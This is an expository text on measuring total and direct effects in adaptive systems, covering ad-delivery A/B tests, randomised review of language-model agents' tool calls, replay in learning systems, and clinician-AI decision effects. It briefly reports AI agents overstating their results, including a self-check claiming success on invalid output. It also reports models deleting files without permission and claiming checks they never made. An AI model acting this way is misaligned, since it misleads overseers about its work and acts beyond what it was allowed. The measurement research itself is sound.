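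Advertisers can compare total purchases among everyone assigned to each advert, including people who never saw it. This shows which advert brings in more business under the platform's delivery system. It also avoids crediting an advert with purchases that people would have made anyway. Meta's ordinary A/B tests can make that error because they count purchases linked to an advert without a control group. But a small effect is hard to detect when few people see the advert. If an advert raises purchases by 1 percentage point among the tenth of users who see it, the difference among everyone assigned is only 0.1 percentage points.

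A platform could isolate the effect of an advert's content on a given audience by adapting the last-moment replacement used in Lift tests. Whenever advert A won an auction, the platform could show A or B at random. The people who saw each advert would then be alike on average, and the difference in their responses would be the direct effect for A's audience.

Braun and Schwartz say that platforms do not offer a way to switch off divergent delivery, and argue that this is because matching adverts to people is too profitable. A platform insider told them that switching off divergent delivery for tests would take two to three years of engineering work.

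Following a 2022 legal settlement in the United States, Meta introduced a Variance Reduction System for housing, employment and credit adverts, which makes the audience's mix of ages, genders and races more like that of all eligible users. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined this system using pairs of adverts. Other advertisers can opt in, but Corpus and Koenecke report that this raises costs significantly. They instead split their Google campaign into several campaigns with separate budgets, which reduced the skew. These campaigns targeted users by Google's gender labels but still included users without a label, whom advertisers cannot target directly. Either approach could make two adverts' audiences more alike demographically, but within each demographic group the algorithm could still choose people with different interests for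 each advert.

### Two readings of the same result

The right estimand depends on the decision, so an advertiser who will keep using the same delivery system may want the combined effect of content and audience. If the bicycle shop wants clicks from the same platform, it should choose advert A, even though the extra clicks come entirely from the audience the algorithm chose. For this reason, Burtch and colleagues regard divergent delivery as an intentional feature. However, the result may not last, because after the test ends the algorithm keeps learning who responds to each advert.

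The test does not help the shop choose a picture for a poster, because no algorithm will choose who sees the poster. Braun and Schwartz report that one Fortune 500 company's analytics team uses online tests to choose material for television, where experiments are harder to run.

Academic researchers make a similar mistake when they use these tests to study how people react to a message. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that the marketing literature often misdescribes these tests. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), a summary of Braun and Schwartz's work, recommends that companies and academics disclose the problem when they report results. The bicycle shop could accurately report that advert A had a higher click rate among the people Meta chose for it than advert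 B had among a different set of people.

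## Experiments on language-model agents

A language-model agent chooses each action based on the record of its task so far, including its instructions, earlier actions and their results. An intervention partway through the task changes this record, so it can change every action that follows. Suppose a shop's agent handles each request with two tool calls, one to look up an order and one to change it. If a reviewer corrects the order number in the lookup, the agent then changes a different order.

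Suppose the agent completes 50% of tasks without any review and 75% when a reviewer checks both calls. An operator could measure these rates by randomly assigning half of the tasks to have every call reviewed and the rest to have none reviewed. The trial would show a gain of 25 percentage points, but not which review produced it. The two averages would be the same whether reviewing the lookup alone produced the whole gain or none of it.

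Checking which calls the reviewer corrected would not answer the question. Agents probably make more mistakes on difficult tasks, which also fail more often for other reasons, so corrections could appear to cause failure even if they help.

### A coin toss at every call

Sawarni and colleagues avoid this problem by tossing a separate coin for each proposed tool call. The design comes from micro-randomised trials, in which health researchers repeatedly test prompts and other support on the same person.

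Earlier reviews can influence which calls the agent proposes, but they do not bias the comparison at a later call, because the coin is tossed only after the agent proposes that call. Among tasks with the same history up to that call, the coin toss alone determines which ones get a review.

For the shop's agent, this design produces four kinds of task. Suppose their success rates are:

| | Change not reviewed | Change reviewed |
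|---|---|---|
| Lookup not reviewed | 50% | 70% |
| Lookup reviewed | 70% | 75% |

### Blip effects and policy gains

The blip effect of a review is the change in the expected final outcome when the experimenter reviews one call instead of running it directly, given everything that has happened in the task so far. Sawarni and colleagues write it as

b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h]

Here h is the history before call t, and π is the rule for choosing which later calls get a review. Yₜ(1; π) and Yₜ(0; π) are the final outcomes with and without a review of call t.

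The blip effect depends on π. If later reviews stay random, the shop's agent succeeds 72.5% of the time after a reviewed lookup and 60% of the time after an unreviewed one, so the blip effect is 12.5 percentage points. If there are no later reviews, the success rates are 70% and 50%, and the blip effect is 20 points. Reviewing the lookup helps more in the second case because nobody will check the change.

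An operator choosing what to review needs another quantity, the policy gain. For a group of calls G, such as all order changes, it compares a policy of reviewing every call in the group, and no others, with a policy of never reviewing:

Δ(G) = V(review every call in G) − V(never review)

V is the average outcome when the operator follows the policy throughout each task. The example gives these values, in percentage points:

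| Calls in the group | Blip effect, later reviews random | Blip effect, no later reviews | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 12.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Changes | 12.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Both | 12.5 | 16.25 | 25 |

The blip effect for changes is an average over the situations that arise during the experiment, in which half of the changes follow a reviewed lookup. Reviewing the change adds 5 points in those tasks and 20 in the others. A policy of reviewing only changes gains 20 points, since no lookup is reviewed. Reviewing both kinds of call gains 25 points instead of 40, because the two reviews often prevent the same failure. An operator therefore can't calculate a policy's gain by adding up blip effects.

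None of these quantities is a direct effect, because the rule π fixes which later calls get a review but the agent still chooses which calls to make. Suppose reviewing the lookup helps only because the agent then changes the right order. If the experimenter forced the agent to make the change it would have made without the review, the agent would change the wrong order and the task would fail as before. The direct effect would be zero, although the blip effect without later reviews is 20 points.

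To measure a controlled direct effect, the experimenter would have to impose the same later calls on tasks with and without the review.

### What randomisation supports and what needs a model

Random assignment is enough to identify the blip effect when later reviews stay random. At any given history, the effect equals the average outcome of tasks with a review at that call minus that of tasks without one. The analyst does not need to know how the agent works. But the tasks must not affect one another, so the agent cannot carry memories from one task to the next.

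In practice, two tasks rarely have identical histories. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train a model to predict each task's outcome from its history, and correct the predictions with the actual outcomes. Let m₁ and m₀ be the predicted outcomes with and without a review, and Y the actual outcome. Each call then contributes

m₁ − m₀ + 2(Y − m₁) if it had a review

m₁ − m₀ − 2(Y − m₀) if it did not

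The factor of 2 is there because each call had a one-in-two chance of a review. These contributions give the right answer on average even if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the true success rates are 80% with a review and 60% without, but the model predicts 70% and 60%. Reviewed calls contribute an average of 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 points and unreviewed calls contribute 10 points. The average over all calls is 20 points, which is the true effect. Better predictions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't change its average.

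With unlimited data, random assignment would also identify both the policy gain and the blip effect without later reviews. But a task with ten calls remaining has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting no further reviews, so a real experiment contains very few such tasks. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a structural nested mean model. They assume that the blip effect is a weighted sum of features of the history, such as which tool the agent proposes and whether an earlier call returned an error. The analyst estimates the effects of later reviews, subtracts them from the outcome, and attributes the remaining difference to the current review.

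In the shop example, reviewing the change adds 5 percentage points to the success rate after a reviewed lookup and 20 after an unreviewed one. Subtracting these amounts wherever the change was reviewed leaves success rates of 70% with a reviewed lookup and 50% with an unreviewed one. The 20-point difference is the correct blip effect of reviewing the lookup without later reviews.

But if the model includes only a single, constant effect of reviewing a change, it subtracts the average, 12.5 points, after both kinds of lookup. The success rates then become 66.25% and 53.75%, and the estimate is 12.5 points instead of 20. More data would not correct this error, so the margins of error for these estimates are valid only if the model has the right form.

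### Results of reviewing tool calls

One experiment used τ-bench Retail, a simulated shop in which a language model plays the customers. The agents were two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the reviewer was GPT-6 Luna at a high effort setting. The reviewer could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer, but could not look anything up in the shop's database.

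With GPT-5 nano, reviews raised the success rate both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The gain was clear for the tools that cancel orders and change items, but not for the tool that changes payments. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had almost no effect on average, but reviewing requests for account details helped.

The estimated policy gains depend on a model, so Sawarni and colleagues checked nine of them for GPT-5 nano by implementing the policies. Each policy required review of one type of call, such as requests for order details. They ran 456 tasks under each policy and compared the results with the model-based estimates from the original 2,280 randomised trajectories. Both methods estimated a gain for all nine policies. The two 95% confidence intervals overlapped for every policy, and the estimate from the new runs fell within the model-based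 interval for eight of them.

This is good evidence that the model's estimates of policy gains are roughly right for this agent in this shop, though intervals can overlap even when the gains differ considerably. The method also needs fewer runs than direct testing, which took 4,104 runs for nine policies. The 2,280 randomised trajectories can provide estimates for all nine and for other policies.

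In another experiment, the agents worked in ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with tools for tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. The benchmark gives partial credit for incomplete work. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls that dealt with time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). An operator who looked only at the whole group could miss a tool worth reviewing.

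The evidence for the timestamp tool is weaker than its interval suggests, because the experiment covered 49 groups of calls and each interval allows for error in only one comparison. If reviews had no effect on any group, we would still expect two or three intervals to exclude zero. The timestamp tool's interval implies a p-value of about 0.02, whereas the simplest correction for 49 comparisons requires about 0.001. Sawarni and colleagues suggest using such results to choose targets for new trials.

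More advanced models might already solve most of the tasks in these benchmarks, so reviews could help those models less. Real customers may also react differently from simulated ones when a reviewer adds a question.

### Effort settings and outcomes beyond the score

An intervention can change how an agent works while barely affecting its score. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), to build statistical models of how people play a cooperative word game. The main intervention was to vary the agents' reasoning-effort setting across three levels.

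In some runs the task was to predict a player's next move, and in others it was to simulate whole games. He and colleagues also varied the score the agent had to optimise and the data it received. They ran each of the 144 combinations once and dropped four runs in which the simulated players broke the rules of the game too often.

Effort had little detectable effect on the four target scores. Its overall effect was not statistically significant for any of them after correction for multiple tests. However, each test used only 32 to 36 runs, so it could have missed a modest improvement, and one of the simulation scores did rise fairly steadily with effort (p = 0.009 for the trend). The changes in how the agents worked were much clearer:

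| Median per run | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, Claude Code | 29,400 | 91,600 |
| Tokens, Codex | 69,600 | 170,500 |
| Lines of code submitted, Claude Code | 165 | about 260 |
| Lines of code submitted, Codex | 127 | about 260 |

The token counts exclude text that the agents reread from a cache. An experiment that recorded only the target score would not have detected the two- to threefold increase in new-token use.

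He and colleagues also combined performance and cost into one measure with equal weights. More effort lowered this measure for both agents on all four target scores, and seven of the eight declines were statistically significant after correction. The declines partly reflect the choice of weights, since any extra cost counts against the agent. A user who cares mainly about quality might judge the same runs differently.

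The effort setting affects the outcome only through the agent's actions, so its direct effect, meaning its effect with those actions held fixed, is zero by definition. The extra tokens and longer code are a response to the setting, but they have no direct effect to offset.

An offset is more likely when the training data is halved, because an agent could compensate by working harder on the remaining data. Halving the data clearly lowered performance on only one of the four target scores. The agents may have compensated on the others, or the missing data may not have been useful. As with the two notification apps, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right from the total effect alone.

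The agents' reports would be a poor substitute for an independent score, because the agents often overestimated their performance when the task was to simulate games. In one of the dropped runs, at the highest effort setting, the agent's own check indicated success although nearly all of its simulated games were invalid.

### First choices and later corrections

An agent that gets new information as it works can correct a bad first choice. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this by giving them records of earlier work that matched scores to the wrong actions.

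In a planning experiment, an agent running GPT-6 Astra had to choose one of 96 ways to train a classifier. It started with the results of eight earlier trials, ran three new trials and then submitted a final choice. In a debugging experiment, the same model had to fix a bug with one of twelve candidate patches, starting with the test results of four earlier attempts. In both experiments, the new results the agent obtained were accurate.

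Language models can make different choices even when nothing has changed. For the planning experiment, Xu and colleagues allowed for this by running each task twice in each condition and calculating

Corrected change = disagreement between conditions − average disagreement within a condition

If choices differ 80% of the time between conditions and 10% of the time within each, the corrected change is 70 percentage points. The debugging figures below are uncorrected.

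| | First choice changed | Final choice changed | Final score, correct records | Final score, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (48 tasks) | 71% | 88% | 0.618 | 0.359 |
| Debugging (24 tasks) | 60% | 17% | 1.000 | 0.875 |

Changing the order of the records or renaming the actions had little or no effect on the final choice, as long as each score stayed with the right action. The agents were therefore responding to the scores themselves.

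In debugging, most of the effect on the first choice had disappeared by the end, presumably because new tests exposed the patches that did not work. In planning, the false scores affected the final choice more than the first, possibly because a false score could remain the highest on record even after three accurate new results.

For comparison with the planning agent, a simple random search tried three configurations at random and submitted the one with the best recorded result. Swapping the scores lowered its final score from 0.610 to 0.443, a loss of 0.167, while the agent lost 0.259. False scores could affect the random search's final choice but not which configurations it tested. The agent's larger loss suggests but does not prove that its choice of experiments made the damage worse, because the agent may also have made its final choice differently.

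The debugging result looks like an offset, but the table shows only how often the agent returned to its usual choice. To calculate the offset in the outcome, we would also need to know how the agent would have scored if it had submitted its first patch without further tests.

In a related experiment with three GPT-5.6 models, Xu and colleagues attached the wrong action names to the scores in the agent's memory and followed its next 24 choices. When the memory stayed frozen, 87% to nearly 100% of these choices changed, depending on the model and the names. When the agent added the result of each new choice to its memory, 94% to nearly 100% changed, so learning from new results did not bring the choices back to normal. But Xu and colleagues treat the two sets of percentages as estimates of different quantities, so the difference between them does not measure how much the agent's later learning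 contributed.

### Agents in live use

People who use an agent also respond to it. In June 2026, Arena, a platform on which people use and compare AI models, launched a ranking of agents based on randomised live sessions. Each session gets a randomly chosen orchestrator, the model that decides which tools to call. One week had 128,244 sessions, averaging about 16.5 tool calls each. A model's effect is its average outcome minus the average outcome for a baseline mix, in which every model is usually equally likely.

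Because the random choice applies to a whole session, the comparison measures a total effect that includes responses by both the agent and the user. It cannot show which step made the difference. Arena reports that many people hand over a whole job at first but take back some control after seeing the agent's first response. It also found that some lower-priced models cost more to use, because they took more steps or users needed more turns to get what they wanted.

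Two of the ranking's original five measures apply only after something has gone wrong. "Steerability" is how often an agent successfully acts on a user's correction, and "bash recovery" is how quickly it recovers from a failed command. If the analysis compares only sessions in which such a problem occurred, random assignment no longer makes the groups alike.

A model can fix a larger share of its mistakes because it makes more trivial ones. Suppose two models each make five serious mistakes in 100 sessions and fix two of them when the user objects. One also makes 15 trivial mistakes and fixes them all, so it has fixed 85% of its mistakes, while the other has fixed 40%. An operator could avoid this problem by counting unresolved mistakes across all sessions, which gives three for each model. Arena updated its measures and definitions in November 2026.

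The platform also tracks harm that a user's approval might not reflect. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), its Alignment Index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena introduced the index with results for 27 models from 90,000 sessions, and reported that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made.

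### Reoptimising or merely continuing the task

None of these experiments measures an offset by a deployed agent. Arena sessions involve real use, but the platform has no condition that holds an agent's later actions fixed. The other experiments took place in simulations or other controlled settings, and they also did not measure the direct effect, which is needed to calculate an offset.

A change in an agent's later actions counts as reoptimisation only if the new actions serve the agent's objective better than the old ones would have done after the intervention. The actions may also differ by chance, or because the intervention made a step pointless, as when a reviewer blocks an order and the agent has no delivery to track.

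Suppose a shop removes the refund tool from its agent in a random half of tasks. The agent completes 80% of tasks with the tool, and would complete 20% without it if it kept to its old actions. One version of the agent responds to the removal by apologising and closing the request. It still completes 20%, so the offset is zero even though its actions have changed. Another version offers store credit and completes 65%. It recovers 45 of the 60 percentage points lost, an offset of 75%.

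For the version that offers store credit, a two-arm trial would measure only the 15-point loss. To calculate the offset, the operator also needs to estimate the success rate without the tool when the agent keeps to its old actions, which is 20% here.

Even an offset of 75% might come from a fixed script that offers store credit whenever a refund fails. The operator could check this by telling the agent, in a random half of the tasks without the tool, that store credit does not count as a solution. An agent pursuing its objective should then look for another remedy, while a fixed script would still offer store credit.

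## Replay and simulation: what can be learned without a new live experiment

Developers usually keep records of what an AI system observed and did. To replay a record, a researcher changes one event in it, reruns the system's program from that point and compares the result with the original. This affects no real users, and the researcher can repeat it as often as necessary.

Suppose a recommender learned from 1,000 sessions in turn, and a researcher wants to know how the tenth affected it. Deleting the tenth session and retraining on the other 999 would not capture the full effect. Without the tenth session, the recommender would have shown different videos from the eleventh onwards, and the record does not contain users' reactions to those videos. To include these reactions, the researcher needs something that can respond to new actions, such as a simulator or real users.

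The total effect is easier to measure than the direct effect in a live trial, but harder to measure with replay. The system's response to a change appears in the later data. Retraining on the recorded data keeps those later data as they were without the change, as in a natural direct effect. The total effect depends on the data that the system would have produced with the change, which nobody collected.

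### Replay and interventional effects

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, defines both effects for systems that collect data as they learn. Each event has a weight w in the learner's update. The usual weight is 1, and a weight of 0 means that the event happened but the learner did not learn from it. Let D(w) be the data that the learner goes on to collect, and F(D; w) a measure of the final learner, such as its expected reward. With the history up to the event held fixed, the average effects of deleting the lesson are

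Replay effect = E[F(D(1); 0) − F(D(1); 1)]

Interventional effect = E[F(D(0); 0) − F(D(1); 1)]

Rege proves that the two can have opposite signs, using a bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the chosen option's reward. In the following example, option A always gives a reward of 1, while option B gives a reward of 1 95% of the time and otherwise nothing. The learner starts with a 25% chance of choosing A. In the first round it chooses A, gets the reward, and raises this chance to 50%. It then chooses again and learns from that result too.

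If p is the learner's current chance of choosing A, a reward from A raises the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.5/p in the second round. A reward from B lowers them by 1.5/(1 − p), and no reward leaves them unchanged. The table compares a learner that keeps what it learned in the first round with one that loses it.

| Second round | Chance of this, lesson kept | Chance of this, lesson deleted | Final chance of choosing A, lesson kept | Final chance of choosing A, lesson deleted |
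|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 50% | 25% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| B pays | 47.5% | 71.25% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| B does not pay | 2.5% | 3.75% | 50% | 25% |

With the lesson, the final chance of choosing A averages 51.1%. Without it, the learner would have chosen A only a quarter of the time in the second round, and the average would have been 28.8%, so the lesson raises the average by about 22 percentage points. Replay puts the average without the lesson at 52.3%, because it keeps the second-round data unchanged and combines the last column with the chances in the second column. It therefore implies that the lesson lowers the average by about 1 point.

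Replay gets the sign wrong because the learner divides each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it. A learner that was unlikely to choose A therefore makes a larger update when A yields a reward, and in replay A yields rewards just as often as before.

Rege's proof uses the same first round and applies whenever B is nearly as good as A and the second learning rate (1.5 here) is above 1. In this bandit a reward of zero causes no update, so the paper's informal explanation, in which a learner gets no reward and corrects itself, cannot be right here.

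### When recorded data are enough

Rege proves that more replays would not generally identify the interventional effect, even if a researcher knew how likely every possible continuation was in the original system and could replay the changed learner on each of them.

The proof compares environments that react differently to a changed learner. Suppose a recommender's final state depends only on whether the next user clicks, and the chance of a click is normally 50%. In one environment, deleting the previous lesson would lower this chance to 12%, and in another it would raise it to 88%. Every replay is the same in both, since a click always leads to one final state and no click to the other. The replay effect of the deletion is zero in both, but the interventional effect on the chance of ending in the "click" state is −38 percentage points in the first and +38 in the second.

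Recorded data are sufficient if the learner affects its later data only through its choices, and the researcher knows how it makes and updates them. The researcher can then weight each recorded continuation by

(probability of its choices under the changed learner) / (probability of its choices under the original learner)

In the bandit example, continuations that begin with A get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and those that begin with B get 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. Weighting the replayed results this way gives the correct average, 28.8%, without new data.

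The method allows users to react to what the recommender shows them, provided that the record includes what it showed. It fails if the learner's internal state affects users in a way the researcher cannot model. For example, a platform might also use the recommender's predictions to decide who gets a notification. Deleting a lesson would then change who is notified and therefore who opens the app, and the recommender's choice probabilities would not capture this.

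The original learner must also have had some chance of making every choice that the changed learner might make. A recommender that always shows its top-ranked video does not meet this condition. Even when the condition holds, identification assumes unlimited data, and a developer often has a record of only one training run. The weights multiply from round to round, so a few continuations can dominate the estimate, as a few patients could in the LEADER trial.

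Replay becomes more accurate when each event changes the learner only slightly. Rege proves that, if the learner never becomes nearly certain of its choice, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate. But the guarantee is weak over long periods. With choice probabilities between 10% and 90%, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 later rounds, Rege's formula guarantees only that the gap in the final probability is at most 62.5 per unit of weight, even though the replay effect cannot exceed 0.025. The real gap may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

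A researcher with a simulator can also let the changed learner collect new data for a limited number of rounds, then return to the original pattern of data. This omits only the effects of later changes in the data, so it works well if those effects fade quickly. Rege's results are mathematical and do not measure the size of the gap for a deployed recommender or language model.

### Reusing rewards to compare two algorithms

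Replay can also reduce the number of users a live experiment needs. An online shop might use a bandit algorithm to choose which new products to show before it has sales data for them. To compare two algorithms, the shop could run each on a separate stream of T users. But each choice depends on what the algorithm has already learned, so T users provide only one observation of its overall performance. The shop may have to restart both algorithms many times to get a reliable answer.

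Meng, Chen and Gao (2026), in *Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, propose a cheaper design called artificial replay:

1. Run the first algorithm on T users and record each choice and reward.
2. Start the second algorithm with an empty memory. When it chooses an option, give it the earliest unused reward in the record for that option.
3. If there is no unused reward for that option, show the option to a new user and give the algorithm the resulting reward.

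For example, suppose each algorithm makes ten choices. The first chooses product A twice, B three times and C five times, while the second chooses A once, B twice and C seven times. The second algorithm can reuse eight of the first's rewards and needs only two new ones, both for product C. The comparison takes 12 users instead of 20.

The saving is greatest when both algorithms quickly find the best option. If each makes 10,000 choices and chooses an inferior product an average of 100 times, the comparison needs at most 10,200 users on average, instead of 20,000.

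Reusing rewards does not bias the comparison. We can imagine a shuffled stack of rewards for each product, from which both algorithms draw in order. Each algorithm receives the same kind of rewards as it would in a separate trial. It also learns only from rewards for its own choices, so it does not benefit from the other's exploration, as it could if they shared training data.

The estimate can also be more precise, because luck in the shared rewards largely cancels out. If users click on the best product half the time, the difference in total clicks between two separate runs of 10,000 users has a standard deviation of about 71, even if both algorithms nearly always choose that product. With artificial replay, the variance of the difference grows more slowly than the number of users if the number of inferior choices does not grow or vary too much. Meng and colleagues note that some commonly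 used algorithms do not meet this condition. Their simulations with three common types of algorithm support the predicted gains.

The proofs assume that each product's rewards always come from the same distribution. If the shop runs the first algorithm in December and the second in January, the second reuses December rewards for products that the first often chose and collects new January rewards for products that the first rarely chose. A fall in demand after Christmas would make the second algorithm's exploration look worse than it was. The design also does not cover cases where showing a product to one user changes how later users respond to it.

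Artificial replay measures the total effect of switching algorithms, including everything the second algorithm learns from its own choices. It can do this because real users supply the rewards missing from the record.

### Effects through a particular agent's responses

When several people or AI systems make decisions together, a researcher may want to know whose response produced an effect. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider a clinician who can override any treatment an AI system recommends for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

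Suppose the AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. An investigator concludes that the patient would have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. This doesn't prove that E was a better treatment, because recommending E might have led the clinician to override the AI and give treatment D. To measure the effect that runs through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues use three scenarios:

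1. The AI recommends E, and the investigator notes what the clinician does then and at every later step.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did, and the investigator notes its later recommendations.
3. The AI makes the recommendations from the second scenario, but the clinician acts as in the first.

For a patient who died, the clinician-specific effect is the chance of survival in the third scenario. The table compares it with the total effect and with the direct effect, where the AI recommends E but the clinician still accepts it. In each case, a value of 1 means the change would have saved the patient.

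| What would have happened if the AI had recommended E | Total effect | Clinician-specific effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician accepts E, which works | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The clinician gives D, which works, but E would have failed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The clinician gives D, which works, and E would also have worked | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the clinician's response would have saved the patient, but so would treatment E. An investigator who calculated only the clinician-specific effect might wrongly conclude that the AI's choice of treatment made no difference.

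Over several steps, the AI can also respond to the clinician. A simpler approach fixes the AI's later recommendations and blocks the first recommendation's direct influence on the patient. This approach always gives zero for clinicians who ignore the AI and take over whenever a patient becomes critically ill, because the patient's condition never changes and they never act differently. In the three-scenario method, the clinician reacts to the condition that recommending E would have produced.

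*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) builds on this work by splitting the effect that runs through all the agents into a share for each one. It uses the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could be included. Suppose the effect is 0.2 through the clinician alone, 0.1 through the AI's later actions alone, and 0.6 through both. The clinician adds 0.2 when included first and 0.5 when included second, so the clinician's share is 0.35. The AI's share is 0.25, and the two shares add up to 0.6.

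### What the causal model has to supply

Neither recorded data nor further experiments can generally identify agent-specific effects, because these effects depend on what would have happened to the same patient in incompatible scenarios. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add an assumption called noise monotonicity. It treats chance as a hidden number for each event and requires that, in any given circumstances, a higher number never leads to a lower-ranked result.

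Suppose 40% of patients survive with treatment C and 70% with treatment E. A patient who died with C must be among the least fortunate 60%. Under the assumption, only the least fortunate 30% would die with E, so this patient would have had a 50% chance of surviving. Without the assumption, the same survival rates allow any chance from 50% to 100%. A larger trial would not narrow this range.

Under this assumption, the investigator can replay an individual case by finding the values of the hidden numbers that could have produced the record, keeping them fixed, and rerunning the model in each scenario. The investigator also has to rank results that have no natural order, such as a choice between two drugs.

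Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much this ranking matters in a game where six agents move through a network and try to spread out evenly. They had written the game, so they knew the correct effects. Small errors in the agents' estimated behaviour had little influence on the results, particularly when the true effect was small, but a wrong ranking could cause large errors.

The researchers also simulated the sepsis example. In each round, the AI chose among eight treatments, and the clinician could override it. The aim was to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them sooner. The researchers trained the AI on a slightly inaccurate simulator, which gave the clinician reasons to disagree with the AI. The simulator exaggerated how well antibiotics work and understated the benefit of drugs that raise blood pressure.

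One study generated 100 failed cases for each level of the clinician's trust in the AI, and looked for single changes that would have raised the chance of survival by at least 80 percentage points. With trust at 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale, nearly 40% of such changes to the AI's actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Much of the apparent benefit of a different recommendation could therefore have come through the clinician. This figure applies only to changes with very large effects in cases that ended badly.

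The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician always accepted the AI's advice. A standard path-specific measure remained positive even then, which is a good reason to prefer the new measure. However, a clinician who never overrides the AI has no separate response that could produce an effect, so the zero mainly confirms that the new measure works as intended. The researchers did not know the sepsis simulator's true causal model, so they had to assume a ranking. Five other randomly chosen rankings gave similar patterns.

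### Simulated and real responses

The clinician in the sepsis experiment was a program with a fixed level of trust. A real clinician might lose confidence after one bad recommendation, or stop checking after a long run of good ones. Either would change the effect that runs through the clinician, and simulating more patients would not reveal that change.

The same problem arises with simulated users. In the notification example, suppose a simulator correctly predicts how the recommender will change its feeds, but real viewers respond to the new feeds only half as strongly as simulated ones. The simulator predicts that the new feeds will recover 8 of the 10 lost minutes, for a total effect of −2 minutes. With real viewers, they would recover only 4, for a total effect of −6 minutes. Repeating the simulation would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

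An operator can test a simulator by using it to predict the result of a live trial that was not used to build it. Matching the total effect alone is weak support for the simulator, because two systems can have the same total effect but different direct effects, as the two notification apps did. A better test is to also predict viewing time with the feed held fixed.
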